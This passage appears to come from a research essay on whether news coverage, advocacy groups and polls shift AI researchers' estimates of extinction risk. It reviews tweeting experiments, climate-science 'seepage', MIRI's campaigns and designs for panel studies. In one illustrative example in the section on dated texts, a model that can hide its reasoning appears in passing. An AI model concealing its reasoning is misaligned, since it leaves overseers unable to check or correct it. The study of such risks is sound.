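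Branch and colleagues, all experienced science communicators, chose five recent papers at random from a journal, tweeted one and used the other four as controls. They repeated this ten times for each of 11 journals. In the five journals with download data, readers downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet. Three years later, the tweeted papers had slightly more citations, but the difference could have been due to chance. Branch and colleagues concluded that scientists should not expect tweeting to raise their citation counts, and suggested that tweets and citations are usually correlated because good papers attract both.

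I think the trials' results conflict less than their conclusions do. In the public health journal, promoted papers received 4.11 citations against 3.65 for the others, an increase of about 13%. Davis's reanalysis of the chest surgery papers gives 12%, the same as the heart trial's final figure, and the remaining two trials found increases of between 7% and 19%. All of these results are consistent with promotion raising citations by roughly a tenth, but most of the trials were too small to distinguish that from no effect. Branch and colleagues estimate that they would have needed to tweet between 330 and 770 papers, rather than 110, to detect effects of the size they observed. A combined analysis might still find no effect, especially if trials with disappointing results went unpublished.

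The average experimental tweet brought only 18 clicks to the paper, so a weak result is not surprising. Many followers of well-known scientists are also members of the public, who don't cite papers. In *If I tweet will you cite later?*, Tonia and colleagues posted about each public health paper three times, but their journal's Twitter account started with only 403 followers.

### Social media and AI papers

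Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) report in *Position* that AI researchers use X much more than ecologists or surgeons do. They studied AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who post links to new AI papers for large audiences. The two shared half of these papers within a day of release. Weissburg and colleagues matched each paper with another from the same conference or journal and year, on a similar topic and by similarly prominent researchers. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their matches. The figures for Komatsuzaki were 31 and 12.

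AK and Komatsuzaki did not choose papers at random, so the earmark problem applies here too. They may be good at spotting papers that other people will want to cite. To deal with this, Weissburg and colleagues used the scores that conference reviewers had given the papers. A tweet should not affect a reviewer's score, so if the shared papers had been better, their scores should have been higher. Shared and unshared papers had about the same scores in the 939 pairs with scores available, and an effect on citations remained after the researchers adjusted for the scores.

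That is a sensible check, but reviewers and citing researchers value different things. A paper with useful code, a large dataset or a famous laboratory's name on it may attract both a tweet and hundreds of citations without impressing a reviewer. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than the gap in medians, though it could still be larger than in ecology because so many people who read these accounts write AI papers themselves.

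If AI researchers get much of their news this way, studies of newspapers will miss a large part of what they see. In September 2026, Hubinger responded to a post by Coxon before most newsrooms had covered it. In a survey that asked AI researchers how often they read newspapers, someone like Hubinger would have counted as barely exposed. Press coverage also circulates on X, where a researcher may see a headline that a colleague posted to mock it.

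Citations are an especially poor measure of what company researchers pay attention to, because people who train models at a company may publish little. If their focus changed, it might show instead in which internal team they join or what they raise at meetings, which outsiders can rarely observe.

### What scientists get from talking to journalists

In 2008 Hans Peter Peters and colleagues published a survey of researchers in epidemiology and stem cell science in the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France. The survey had 1,354 respondents, according to Backreaction's *Scientists and the Mass Media* (2008). About 70% had dealt with journalists in the previous three years. Of these, 46% thought the contact had been mostly good for their careers and 3% thought it mostly bad.

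Devitt (2008), in *Scientists see bright side of working with media*, reports that 57% of the scientists surveyed by Peters and colleagues were mostly pleased with their latest media appearance and only 6% were unhappy. Dunwoody, who worked on the survey, suggested that visible research looks more credible to potential funders. This gives scientists a reason to adjust to what journalists want, which is the first step in medialization. But the researchers asked about perceived rewards and did not test whether scientists had changed their research or opinions to get them.

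In stem cell science, the journalists mostly talked to senior, productive scientists. Brennen and colleagues found that in AI, ties to industry predicted press attention, but citations did not. The results may differ because the fields do, or because one team asked scientists about their contacts with journalists while the other counted names in print. Either way, we shouldn't assume that the press picks out the most accomplished researchers in AI the way it seems to have done in stem cell science.

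Peters's team also cautioned that the answers might differ in more publicly controversial fields, such as climate science, and AI is now one of those fields. How an interview affects a company researcher's career also depends on whether the employer likes what the researcher says. Hinton left Google before speaking out, while a researcher with good news about a product may have the company's press office arrange the interview.

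### Climate scientists under public pressure

Climate science offers the closest evidence on whether public argument changes experts' judgement, though this evidence is much less rigorous than a randomised trial. In *Seepage*, Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues (2015) argued that climate change denial had influenced how climate scientists described their own findings, including scientists who knew the denial was wrong and were rebutting it.

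The main example Lewandowsky and colleagues gave was the slower rise in surface temperatures in the years after 1998. Opponents of climate policy said global warming had stopped, and scientists began to write papers about a "pause" or "hiatus". Lewandowsky and colleagues regarded the slowdown as an ordinary fluctuation and thought scientists had accepted the policy opponents' framing of it.

"Seepage: Climate change denial and its effect on the scientific community" (2015) proposed three psychological mechanisms. Stereotype threat is the fear of confirming an unflattering belief about one's group, which might make a scientist accused of alarmism play down a worrying result. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when people in a majority wrongly think few others agree with them, often because the minority is loud. The third-person effect is the belief that propaganda sways other people but not oneself,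 which could leave scientists off guard. All three are well known in psychology, but the paper argues only that they could affect scientists and doesn't show that they did.

In *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* (2016), Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues disputed the premise, arguing that observations supported the slowdown and that it was worth explaining. One of them was Michael Mann, whom climate change deniers had attacked for years and who seems unlikely to have been swayed by their talking points. If Fyfe and colleagues are right, the same temperature record led deniers to exploit the "pause" and scientists to study it. Scientists may still have picked up the word "pause" from the public argument.

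Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) made a related argument in *Climate change prediction*. They found that official assessments had underestimated important effects of warming more often than they had exaggerated them, although critics often accuse climate scientists of exaggerating. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it largely to scientific norms such as restraint and dispassion. On this account, accusations of alarmism would make scientists more cautious, but scientists might understate frightening results even if they never saw any press coverage.

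Predictions of warming itself show no clear tendency of that kind. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 older projections of global temperature with observations. Ten were consistent with the observations, and the number rose to 14 after adjusting for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. This does not refute Brysse and colleagues, who also considered effects such as the loss of ice sheets, but it suggests that scientists' caution varies with the subject.

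AI researchers risk being called doomers or salesmen if they warn of extinction, and looking complacent if they dismiss it, especially among colleagues who have signed public warnings. Seepage could therefore push their public statements in either direction, depending on where they work. Pluralistic ignorance may be the most relevant of the three mechanisms, since the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement set out to counter it.

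Climate scientists can also eventually check their forecasts against measured temperatures. AI researchers can do much the same with forecasts of capabilities, but they have no record of past extinctions to help them judge whether a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5% is understating it, exaggerating it, or repeating a number that sounds respectable.

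## How advocacy groups respond to coverage and try to produce it

Advocacy groups, whether alarmed about AI risk or sceptical of it, organise some of the public argument around AI researchers. They work hard to get experts into the news by collecting signatures, finding people for interviews, commissioning surveys and sometimes paying for the reporting. Several have published their plans, so we can check whether they are trying to change experts' minds.

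### MIRI's replies to scientists

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked mostly on technical research from 2000 until about 2022. When AI risk made the news in the 2010s, its staff wrote detailed replies to scientists who they thought had misunderstood the argument. Luke Muehlhauser, who then directed MIRI, kept a list of these replies, with entries for the physicist Lawrence Krauss and for AI researchers such as Yann LeCun and Pedro Domingos.

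In November 2014 the website Edge.org ran a discussion called "The Myth of AI", partly in response to remarks by Musk and Hawking. The physicist Lee Smolin thought people worried about AI were just extrapolating from Moore's law, the rapid growth in the power of computer chips. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), MIRI answered that many of its staff, like Bostrom, expected human-level AI later than the most cited AI scientists did. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that people were projecting an alpha male's lust for power onto machines. MIRI agreed that this would be a mistake, but replied that even a system built only to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with everyone else's computers, an argument known as instrumental convergence.

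MIRI next responded to the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher John Searle in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). Searle had argued that a machine without consciousness has no motives, so it cannot have malicious ones. MIRI replied that a system that plans well towards a badly chosen goal is dangerous whether or not it is conscious. This is a good answer to Searle but not to Brooks, who also thought general AI was very far off. MIRI's reply to Brooks was that nobody could be so sure of the date.

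The same reply contains an early theory of how coverage affects experts. MIRI was pleasantly surprised by most of the articles, but thought that many AI researchers had heard the arguments only second-hand or had seen only "melodramatic headlines and tweets". A researcher who spent the day testing software that finds edges in photographs might then dismiss Bostrom as a naive technophobe. If MIRI was right, alarming headlines were making experts *less* receptive to the warnings, the reverse of what critics usually allege. The evidence for this was thin. Searle had read Bostrom's book, and MIRI thought he still misunderstood it in much the same way as people who hadn't.

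### From scientists to governments

MIRI dates its "new wave of public outreach" to early 2023 and Eliezer Yudkowsky's call in TIME for a shutdown. The article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to a question at a White House press briefing, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Page views include sceptics as well as admirers, so they measure only the article's reach.

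According to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, the media also sought interviews with MIRI, and in 2023 wanted more of them, especially with Yudkowsky, than the institute could give. MIRI's communications team began 2024 with two people and soon hired three more. The team ran a press office that arranged interviews, advised documentary makers and answered journalists' background questions.

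In a strategy document from May 2024, MIRI said it wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its main audience was policymakers and their staff. It also hoped to reach some of their advisers, particularly those with national security experience, and the general public, because elected politicians want to please voters. MIRI said it would love to reach officially recognised "AI experts" too, but didn't expect to convince a large majority of them and didn't think it had to. It still wanted to argue with very technical people, who could hold it to a high standard and became its best advocates once persuaded.

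Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. It refused, mainly because it thought a cautious message would never produce laws as drastic as the ones it wanted. It also thought audiences could tell when someone was managing them, and other groups were already making moderate requests. Bluntness may also help with donors. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* reports that MIRI answered "moral clarity" when a grantmaker asked why it deserved money more than its better-connected rivals.

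MIRI's strategy is to use news coverage to introduce people to its more lasting material. It calls interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts "wave" content, because they follow the news, and calls books and websites "rock" content, because they last. Someone might hear a MIRI spokesperson on a talk show, look up the book, and then subscribe to the newsletter, which keeps them thinking about the subject.

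MIRI hoped to change what experts said in public, if not what they believed. It claimed that many people at other organisations agreed with it in private but softened their views in public, and it asked those who had kept quiet about the risk to speak up. If they did, journalists would have many more alarmed people to quote without anyone having become more alarmed.

### The campaign for a book

MIRI put most of its effort in 2025 into *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published that September. In December, MIRI (2025) reported that the book had reached number seven on The New York Times' nonfiction list, that interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares had drawn millions of views, and that members of Congress had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. Reviewers were sharply divided. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned, and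 MIRI expected to spend about $3.2 million of its roughly $8 million budget for 2026 on outreach. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), published on the book's first anniversary, notes that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January 2026.

MIRI said it was too early to judge the book's impact, but saw a promising sign in mainstream coverage of AI, which now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. New models and other campaigners could also have caused that change. When a reader of the fundraising appeal asked how MIRI could tell which of its projects had succeeded, an employee answered that the book "feels like a slam dunk". MIRI knew it lacked better evidence, because the appeal listed a need for someone to measure which arguments worked.

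None of these results concerns AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio endorsed the book, but he had signed the extinction statement two years earlier, so his endorsement is not evidence that the book changed his mind.

MIRI, which already had its own channel for news and analysis, AI StopWatch, published a response to Coxon's resignation called "Meeting the moment". In November 2026 it launched an advertising campaign, Do Not Accept, with plans for a video in cinemas and outdoor adverts in New York. A cinema advert is poorly suited to reaching machine learning researchers. In *rcc's Shortform*, LessWrong user rcc (2026) objected that the advert neither defined superintelligence nor explained why it would be dangerous. Another reader thought this didn't matter, because plenty of people already distrusted AI companies and had heard that AI might kill everyone.

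Other advocates want to reach company researchers. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) argued that most people doing nontechnical work on AI safety were pursuing plans too slow to matter. Jurkovic's recommended alternatives included "lab advocacy", which means getting AI companies to slow down or pause without waiting for governments. If that approach spreads, company researchers will hear directly from campaigners, and it will be harder to attribute any change in the researchers' views to the press.

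### Polls, surveys and tested articles

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letters of 2015 and March 2023, also commissions polls. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute reported that 64% of 2,000 American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible. The pollsters first gave respondents short descriptions of terms such as "superhuman AI", which may have influenced their answers.

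The poll also shows why advocacy groups want researchers' names. 69% of people included AI researchers at universities and non-profits or international bodies among the sources they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. Far fewer chose AI companies or their leaders. The institute has since collected signatures for a Statement on Superintelligence. A banner on its website, above Bensinger's *What to think about machines that think* (2015), advertised the statement as the work of a "stunningly broad coalition" that included AI researchers, faith leaders and actors. A coalition like that helps show public support, but the total number of signatures is little evidence of what AI researchers think.

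Polls can produce very different headlines from the same voters, depending on which alternatives they offer. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which says it polls to inform policymakers, the media and the public, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between two policies at a time. A temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's beat having no regulation by 63% to 17%, but the same ban lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. Advocates of a ban could accurately quote the first result, and opponents the second. The institute published both in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and interpreted the first as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition.

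Advocates also pay for surveys of professionals. On 2 September 2026, six days before Coxon resigned, a think tank released a survey of current and former national security officials and other specialists, with support from the Future of Life Institute. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed ten million people or more by 2050. It also reports that 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them put the chance below 5% but still considered it at or above their limit.

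The survey's announcement lists the Future of Life Institute as a funder and also quotes its head of AI and national security, Hamza Chaudhry, who called the results a "wake up call for policymakers". Retired general Jack Shanahan, who co-wrote the foreword, had also endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, according to MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. These connections don't make the figures wrong, since an interested sponsor can still pay for a careful survey. A bigger problem is that the announcement omits both the total number of respondents and the response rate.

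Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, said that many respondents had needed to update their predictions in recent months, and that the survey had closed before the summer's incidents. This suggests that some of these specialists were already changing their minds before the break-ins made headlines, though Tkeshelashvili did not say why. The think tank also observed that respondents, answering anonymously, broadly agreed that mandatory regulation was necessary, but that this agreement had not led to broad public calls for it.

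Few advocacy groups test how the articles they place affect readers. The Existential Risk Observatory did test its director's TIME essay on American readers. A group could run the same test on researchers, but researchers are harder to recruit, and a group that mainly wants to influence governments has little reason to pay for it.

### Paying for journalism

In October 2026 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism announced it would give out at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, reports that the money is for newsrooms, media ventures and series focused on AI, and could pay for new reporting teams. The first grant, of $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make for the American broadcaster NPR. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end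 of 2027*, adds that NPR will receive a separate $250,000.

Critics of such funding mostly object to its source. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, described Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement. Tarbell has received about $26 million since 2022, according to Manifund's grants database (*Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*). Coefficient Giving, which Dustin Moskovitz backs, gave 89% of that, Jaan Tallinn gave 8%, and the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000. Moskovitz and Tallinn are among the donors behind the network that Nirit Weiss-Blatt criticises. If they also pay for the reporting, readers may mistake a subsidised story for independent evidence that the risk deserves attention.

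Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who generally favours work on AI safety, raised a milder doubt in a review that Manifund reproduces. He wondered whether journalism needed more of this money, since there was more technology reporting every day.

The best general reply comes from Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026), he argues against vetting donors for their politics, because a newsroom that bans some donors invites doubts about whether it can cover them fairly, and seems to endorse the donors it accepts. Tofel calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism, but he thought its generosity still called for caution. OpenAI has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years. In September it promised a further $5 million in cash and $5 million in product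 credits for a newsroom AI fellowship programme, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026).

Anyone who thinks Tarbell's money buys alarming coverage also has reason to ask what OpenAI's money buys. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios wants to save local news with AI*, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei said of his company's deal with OpenAI that when someone offers to pay for content, the question is "how much are you going to pay me?" Axios later published the November report that OpenAI employees feared the company's unreleased models. So the deal did not prevent that story, although nobody outside the newsroom can know which stories Axios decided not to pursue.

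As with experts, it is unclear whether funding changes what reporters cover or goes to reporters who already covered those subjects. Newton had published an article about warnings from inside OpenAI on the night Coxon resigned, almost a month before Tarbell announced the grant. Testing the two explanations would require comparing reporters' articles from before and after they received funding, which none of the content analyses of AI coverage described earlier did.

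### Sceptical researchers and industry campaigns

Researchers who think that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms use many of the same methods. They answered the 2023 pause letter with public statements, and Oren Etzioni answered alarming headlines with a survey. When many frightening stories appear, these critics also get more chances to be heard, because reporters need someone to disagree. Their complaint about public attention is separate from the question of whether the risk is real.

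Others focus on exposing the campaigners. Ben Goertzel, a longtime researcher of artificial general intelligence, first believed Coxon's story but changed his mind after his son looked into the details. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Goertzel alleged that Coxon had belonged to an organised movement of people worried about AI before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic, and that he chose when to go public with help from the movement's experienced media operation.

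Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, saw no such plan. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) wrote that Coxon was "totally unaware" of what would happen. In Lambert's account, people had issued similar warnings for years, but hardly anyone outside their own community noticed. The Hugging Face breach and AI's mathematical breakthroughs then made the public more willing to listen, and fear drove the reaction. Lambert did not welcome the fact that some of the most extreme views of the risk reached the most people.

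Goertzel and Lambert disagree about the planning, but both thought Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt. If Goertzel is right about Coxon's past, neither the 2026 coverage nor Coxon's work at the two companies can have given him his beliefs. They could only have affected when he decided to speak.

Industry-backed campaigns mostly focus on laws rather than the argument about extinction. Opponents of regulation say that AI is already speeding up drug discovery and giving more people access to legal and medical expertise, and that premature rules would sacrifice those gains and help China. The political committee Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has spent heavily on elections. Its first target was the New York assemblymember Alex Bores, a critic of the industry's lobbying.

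Campaigns like this might affect what AI researchers say, though they are unlikely to persuade researchers that AI is safe and aren't designed to. An engineer whose employer's president is funding the fight against AI laws may hesitate to call for one in public, and an outside observer would then underestimate how worried the company's staff are.

### How signatures become evidence of expert opinion

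In *Today might be my last birthday*, one advocate openly describes the value of experts' names. The advocate used to think that governments were not sane enough to intervene, but now believes that some officials will listen to scientists. The post lists things that make this easier, including the extinction statement signed by hundreds of leading scientists, the endorsements of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize.

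Advocacy and press coverage can reinforce each other. A group asks experts who already share its concern to sign a statement, and newspapers report that experts are worried. The group then cites the coverage, or the list of names, to politicians and to the next people it asks to sign, and more signatures bring more coverage. For example, a week after Coxon resigned, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, made the surge of public attention the lead story of its newsletter. In that issue, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) traced the surge to statements by researchers and chief executives. It described a rise in public attention and did not claim that expert opinion had changed.

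The loop can make a fixed number of worried experts look like a growing number. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 researchers in a field are worried, and 100 of them sign a letter. A year later a second letter also gets 100 signatures, 80 of them from people who signed the first. Someone who remembers only the headlines may think that 200 experts have signed. Only 120 have, and the number of worried researchers is still 300. A sceptical group could run the same campaign among the other 700 and produce an equally impressive list.

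The loop might also change minds. A researcher who had assumed that only cranks worried about extinction could see Hinton's name on a list and reasonably take the danger more seriously. But a new signature doesn't prove that the signer changed their mind. Hinton, for example, signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter, and said he hadn't signed the letter because of his job at Google.

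Better evidence would come from an expert who privately put the risk low before a statement came out and higher afterwards, and who could say which names or articles made the difference. Even then, a new model released in the same month might be the cause, so we would also want to know that similar experts who missed the statement had not changed their estimates. For signatories who turned down an earlier letter, it would be most useful to know whether they disagreed with it then and have since changed their minds, or already agreed and have only become more willing to say so.

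## Studies that could settle the question

Five kinds of study could each supply part of the missing evidence on whether coverage changes researchers' minds.

| Study | Result that would favour press influence | Result that would favour another account |
|---|---|---|
| Panel that questions the same researchers repeatedly | Heavy news readers change their estimates after coverage, even in months without technical news | Everyone changes after a new model, whatever they read (common cause), or nobody changes and the quoted panelists were always the worried ones (source selection) |
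| Survey already under way when a story breaks | Answers change when the story appears | Answers had already changed when the event became known in the field |
| Dated comparison of texts | Wording or mistakes that began in newspapers turn up in researchers' writing | The ideas appear in researchers' posts and talks first |
| Stories delayed or crowded out by other news | Researchers change less when a story gets little space | Researchers change just as much |
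| Random assignment of articles | People sent the articles change more than people who were not | Both groups change equally |

### A panel of researchers

The most useful study would ask the same researchers the same questions every month for at least two years, including months when AI is hardly in the news. They would give their own probability of human extinction from AI, name the field's most important problems, say whether they would sign a public warning, and guess what a typical colleague thinks. Their answers would distinguish changes in what researchers privately believe from changes in which problems they consider important and what they are willing to say publicly.

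People are unreliable at reporting what they have read, so researchers could instead show panelists a list of headlines, including a few invented ones, and ask which they had seen. The invented headlines would expose anyone who ticked everything. If a panelist's estimate changed, researchers would ask why within weeks, while the panelist still remembered the reasons.

Surveying the same researchers repeatedly could help show whether reading the news makes them worry or worry makes them read the news. If the press influences researchers, reading in March should predict a rise in worry by April, whereas if worry drives reading, worry in March should predict more reading in April. But a researcher whose employer has just built an alarming model may start to follow the news and also become more worried, and anyone analyzing the surveys would wrongly attribute the worry to the news.

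The panel would also have to follow people who leave AI research and add newcomers every year, or it would miss shifts in average opinion caused by people joining or leaving the field. Keeping panelists is hard. Of the 129 people who answered before the Harvard book talk, Kestin and Soares could match only 89 to an answer given about an hour later. Monthly questions about extinction may also make panelists think about it more, so a comparison group of researchers should answer only at the start and the end.

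### How many people it would take

Say the aim is to detect a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of researchers who put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. In a study with two separate samples, each sample needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

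people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. That comes to about 1,560 people in each sample, or 3,120 in all.

If the same people answer twice, the calculation depends only on those who cross the 10% line. Call the share who move above it *u* and the share who move below it *d*. Then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*u* + *d* − (*u* − *d*)²] / (*u* − *d*)².

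If 15% of people move up and 10% move down, a panel of about 780 is enough. The panel can be this small only if people give steady answers. If 25% moved up and 20% moved down, perhaps because they typed a different round number each time, the net rise would still be five points, but the panel would need about 1,400 people.

A panel of 780 people could show that opinion had changed, but not that the press had changed it. Showing the effect of the press requires comparing people who read the coverage with people who didn't. To detect a shift five points larger among readers, the study would need about 1,560 people in each group, or 3,120 in total, four times as many as the panel of 780.

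Recruiting a large enough panel would be difficult. O'Donovan and colleagues found no ready-made list of AI researchers, so they built one with 165,226 names from 43,325 papers. At their 4.3% rate of usable replies, and if 60% of panelists stayed to the end, ending with 780 people would require about 30,000 invitations. The version of the study that compares readers with non-readers would require about 120,000, most of the list.

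### The panel that already exists

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, has run a panel called LEAP since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who make monthly forecasts and explain them in writing. The panel also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments.

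LEAP has a baseline from before September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey run from 19 May to 10 June, before the break-in at Hugging Face and three months before Coxon resigned. Experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, a lower bar than extinction. The median estimate was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

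*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the next survey, which closed on 7 July and covered benefits such as longer lives and faster growth. These surveys therefore supply only a "before" measurement. To get an "after", the institute would have to ask the same people the catastrophe question again. It did something similar in spring 2026, when it repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will have changed society by 2040.

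Even if the catastrophe question were repeated, a change in the answers could reflect the break-ins, GPT-6 Astra, the mathematical results or the coverage of Coxon. The May survey would help separate these, because experts also estimated the chance of catastrophe if AI progress by 2030 is slow and if it is rapid. The median estimates for 2050 were 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress.

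An expert might give rapid progress a 20% chance and, for simplicity, slow progress an 80% chance. Using those medians, the expert's overall risk is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%. If new models convince the expert that rapid progress is 60% likely, the risk rises to 3.4%, even though the expert thinks AI is no more dangerous at a given level of ability. An expert persuaded by warnings that companies can't control their systems should instead raise the 5%. This distinction is imperfect, because the Hugging Face breach could also have raised the 5% and a newspaper could persuade someone that progress is fast. Still, if only the expected speed had changed, the coverage of extinction would be an unlikely cause.

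The written explanations could also help. In the May survey, some panelists who expected governments to restrict AI models soon cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Researchers could search the explanations from later months for Coxon, the breach or the mathematical proofs. A panelist who mentions Coxon has at least heard of him, but people may leave out whatever first made them nervous when they justify a forecast.

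LEAP's main weakness for this purpose is its small size. Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry. The rest were economists and think-tank staff. If a quarter of the 120 computer scientists and industry experts crossed a given threshold, in either direction, between two surveys, researchers could reliably detect only a net shift of 12 percentage points or more.

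Answers to the repeated question about AI's effect on society illustrate the problem. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute matched 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both times. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, 15% (about 40 people) had moved up by more than one level and 11% (about 29) had moved down by more than one. Chance alone would produce such an imbalance roughly one time in five. The institute also reports that the experts' average rose by 0.2 levels, and an average uses more of the data than a count of large moves.

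LEAP's experts are also unusual. The institute chose prominent people whom policymakers would consult, and these experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys. On some questions, they have to predict what other panelists will think. For artificial general intelligence, they predict whether more than half of the panel will agree that it exists before 2100. News that colleagues are alarmed or impressed could change a panelist's answer without changing that panelist's own view of the technology. The wording is also easy to misread. According to the discussion below *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after a reader pointed out that it had misdescribed a similar question.

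On 11 September 2026, three days after Coxon resigned, the institute also launched a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by AI models. *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that the forecasts run weekly and that each model searches the web and lists the main sources it used. This produces a dated series, but it has no baseline because it began after the resignation. The models also read the same news whose effect on people is in question.

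### A survey under way when the story breaks

If a major story happens to appear while a large survey is sending out invitations, analysts can compare the answers given before and after it. The survey has to send its invitations in random batches, because people who reply on the first day differ from those who need two reminders. Analysts should then group people by when they were invited, not when they replied, since an alarming headline may prompt worried researchers to open the email.

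The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed national security specialists from 30 April to 15 July 2026 (*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The survey closed just before the Hugging Face incident, so it could not compare opinions before and after it. Even if it had stayed open, with 111 respondents it could have detected only a huge change. LEAP's catastrophe survey also closed too early, two days before the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models.

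On 8 May 2026, three days before LEAP's spring survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result for Mythos on a measure that panelists had been asked to forecast. The institute could compare forecasts made before and after that date to see how quickly experts absorb technical news. This would provide a baseline for a similar comparison around a newspaper story.

In September 2026, a survey with daily batches could have separated the effect of GPT-6 Astra's release on the 3rd from that of Coxon's posts on the evening of the 8th. It could not have separated the effect of the posts from that of OpenAI's announcement about the Millennium Prize problem, which came the same day, or of the newspaper coverage that followed within hours. That would have required other evidence, such as whether a respondent had heard of Coxon but not the proof.

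### Why the order of events is not enough

Researchers could also compare dated texts. They would count how often news stories, papers, conference talks and forum posts mention loss of control each week, then test whether news predicts what experts write next. A simple version is

*E*ₜ = *a* + *bE*ₜ₋₁ + *cN*ₜ₋₁ + error,

where *E* is the amount of expert writing on the subject, *N* is the amount of news and *t* is the week. If *c* is clearly above zero, last week's news helps to predict this week's expert writing, even after allowing for what experts wrote last week. If the reverse equation works better, experts probably lead.

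But *c* can be positive even when news has no effect. Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March that can hide its reasoning. Newspapers report it on 2 March. Researchers spend a few weeks testing the model, post their worries on forums in April and submit papers in June. The news comes a month before the forum posts and three months before the papers, even if every researcher ignored the newspapers, because journalists and researchers are both responding to the model and journalists write faster.

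Adding a list of model releases and accidents to the equation would remove some of this error but not all of it, because a complete list would have to include things that only insiders know about, such as unreleased models.

Repeated mistakes may be better evidence of press influence than timing. Some outlets gave the wrong date for the Hugging Face breach, and a researcher who repeats it in a paper or talk probably got it from the press, or from someone who did. Distinctive phrases could be traced in the same way, much as the wording of chemistry papers revealed the influence of Wikipedia. This would show that the coverage had reached researchers, but not that they had believed it.

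### Stories that other news pushes aside

A study could separate the effect of an event from the effect of its coverage by using unrelated news that changes only the coverage. If a respected researcher publishes a warning on the day of a major earthquake, newspapers may give it two paragraphs instead of a front page. The earthquake has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. If researchers still become as worried as they do after similar warnings on quiet news days, the coverage didn't cause their worry.

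With enough cases, dividing the difference in the rise in concern by the difference in coverage gives the effect per article. Suppose warnings issued on quiet news days get an average of 40 articles and are followed by a three-point rise in the share of worried researchers, while warnings on crowded days get 10 articles and are followed by a 1.5-point rise. The extra 30 articles would account for the extra 1.5 points, or 0.05 points per article. Any rise that coverage doesn't explain would have come from the warning itself, as researchers heard of it elsewhere.

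Comparing warnings released on busy and quiet news days works only if chance decides which warnings fall on busy days. Companies often choose when to release bad news, so the study should use warnings whose dates were fixed in advance, such as those in scheduled reports. An earthquake may also keep researchers off the forums where they would have seen the warning, which would make the effect of press coverage look larger than it is. There may be only a handful of suitable cases a year.

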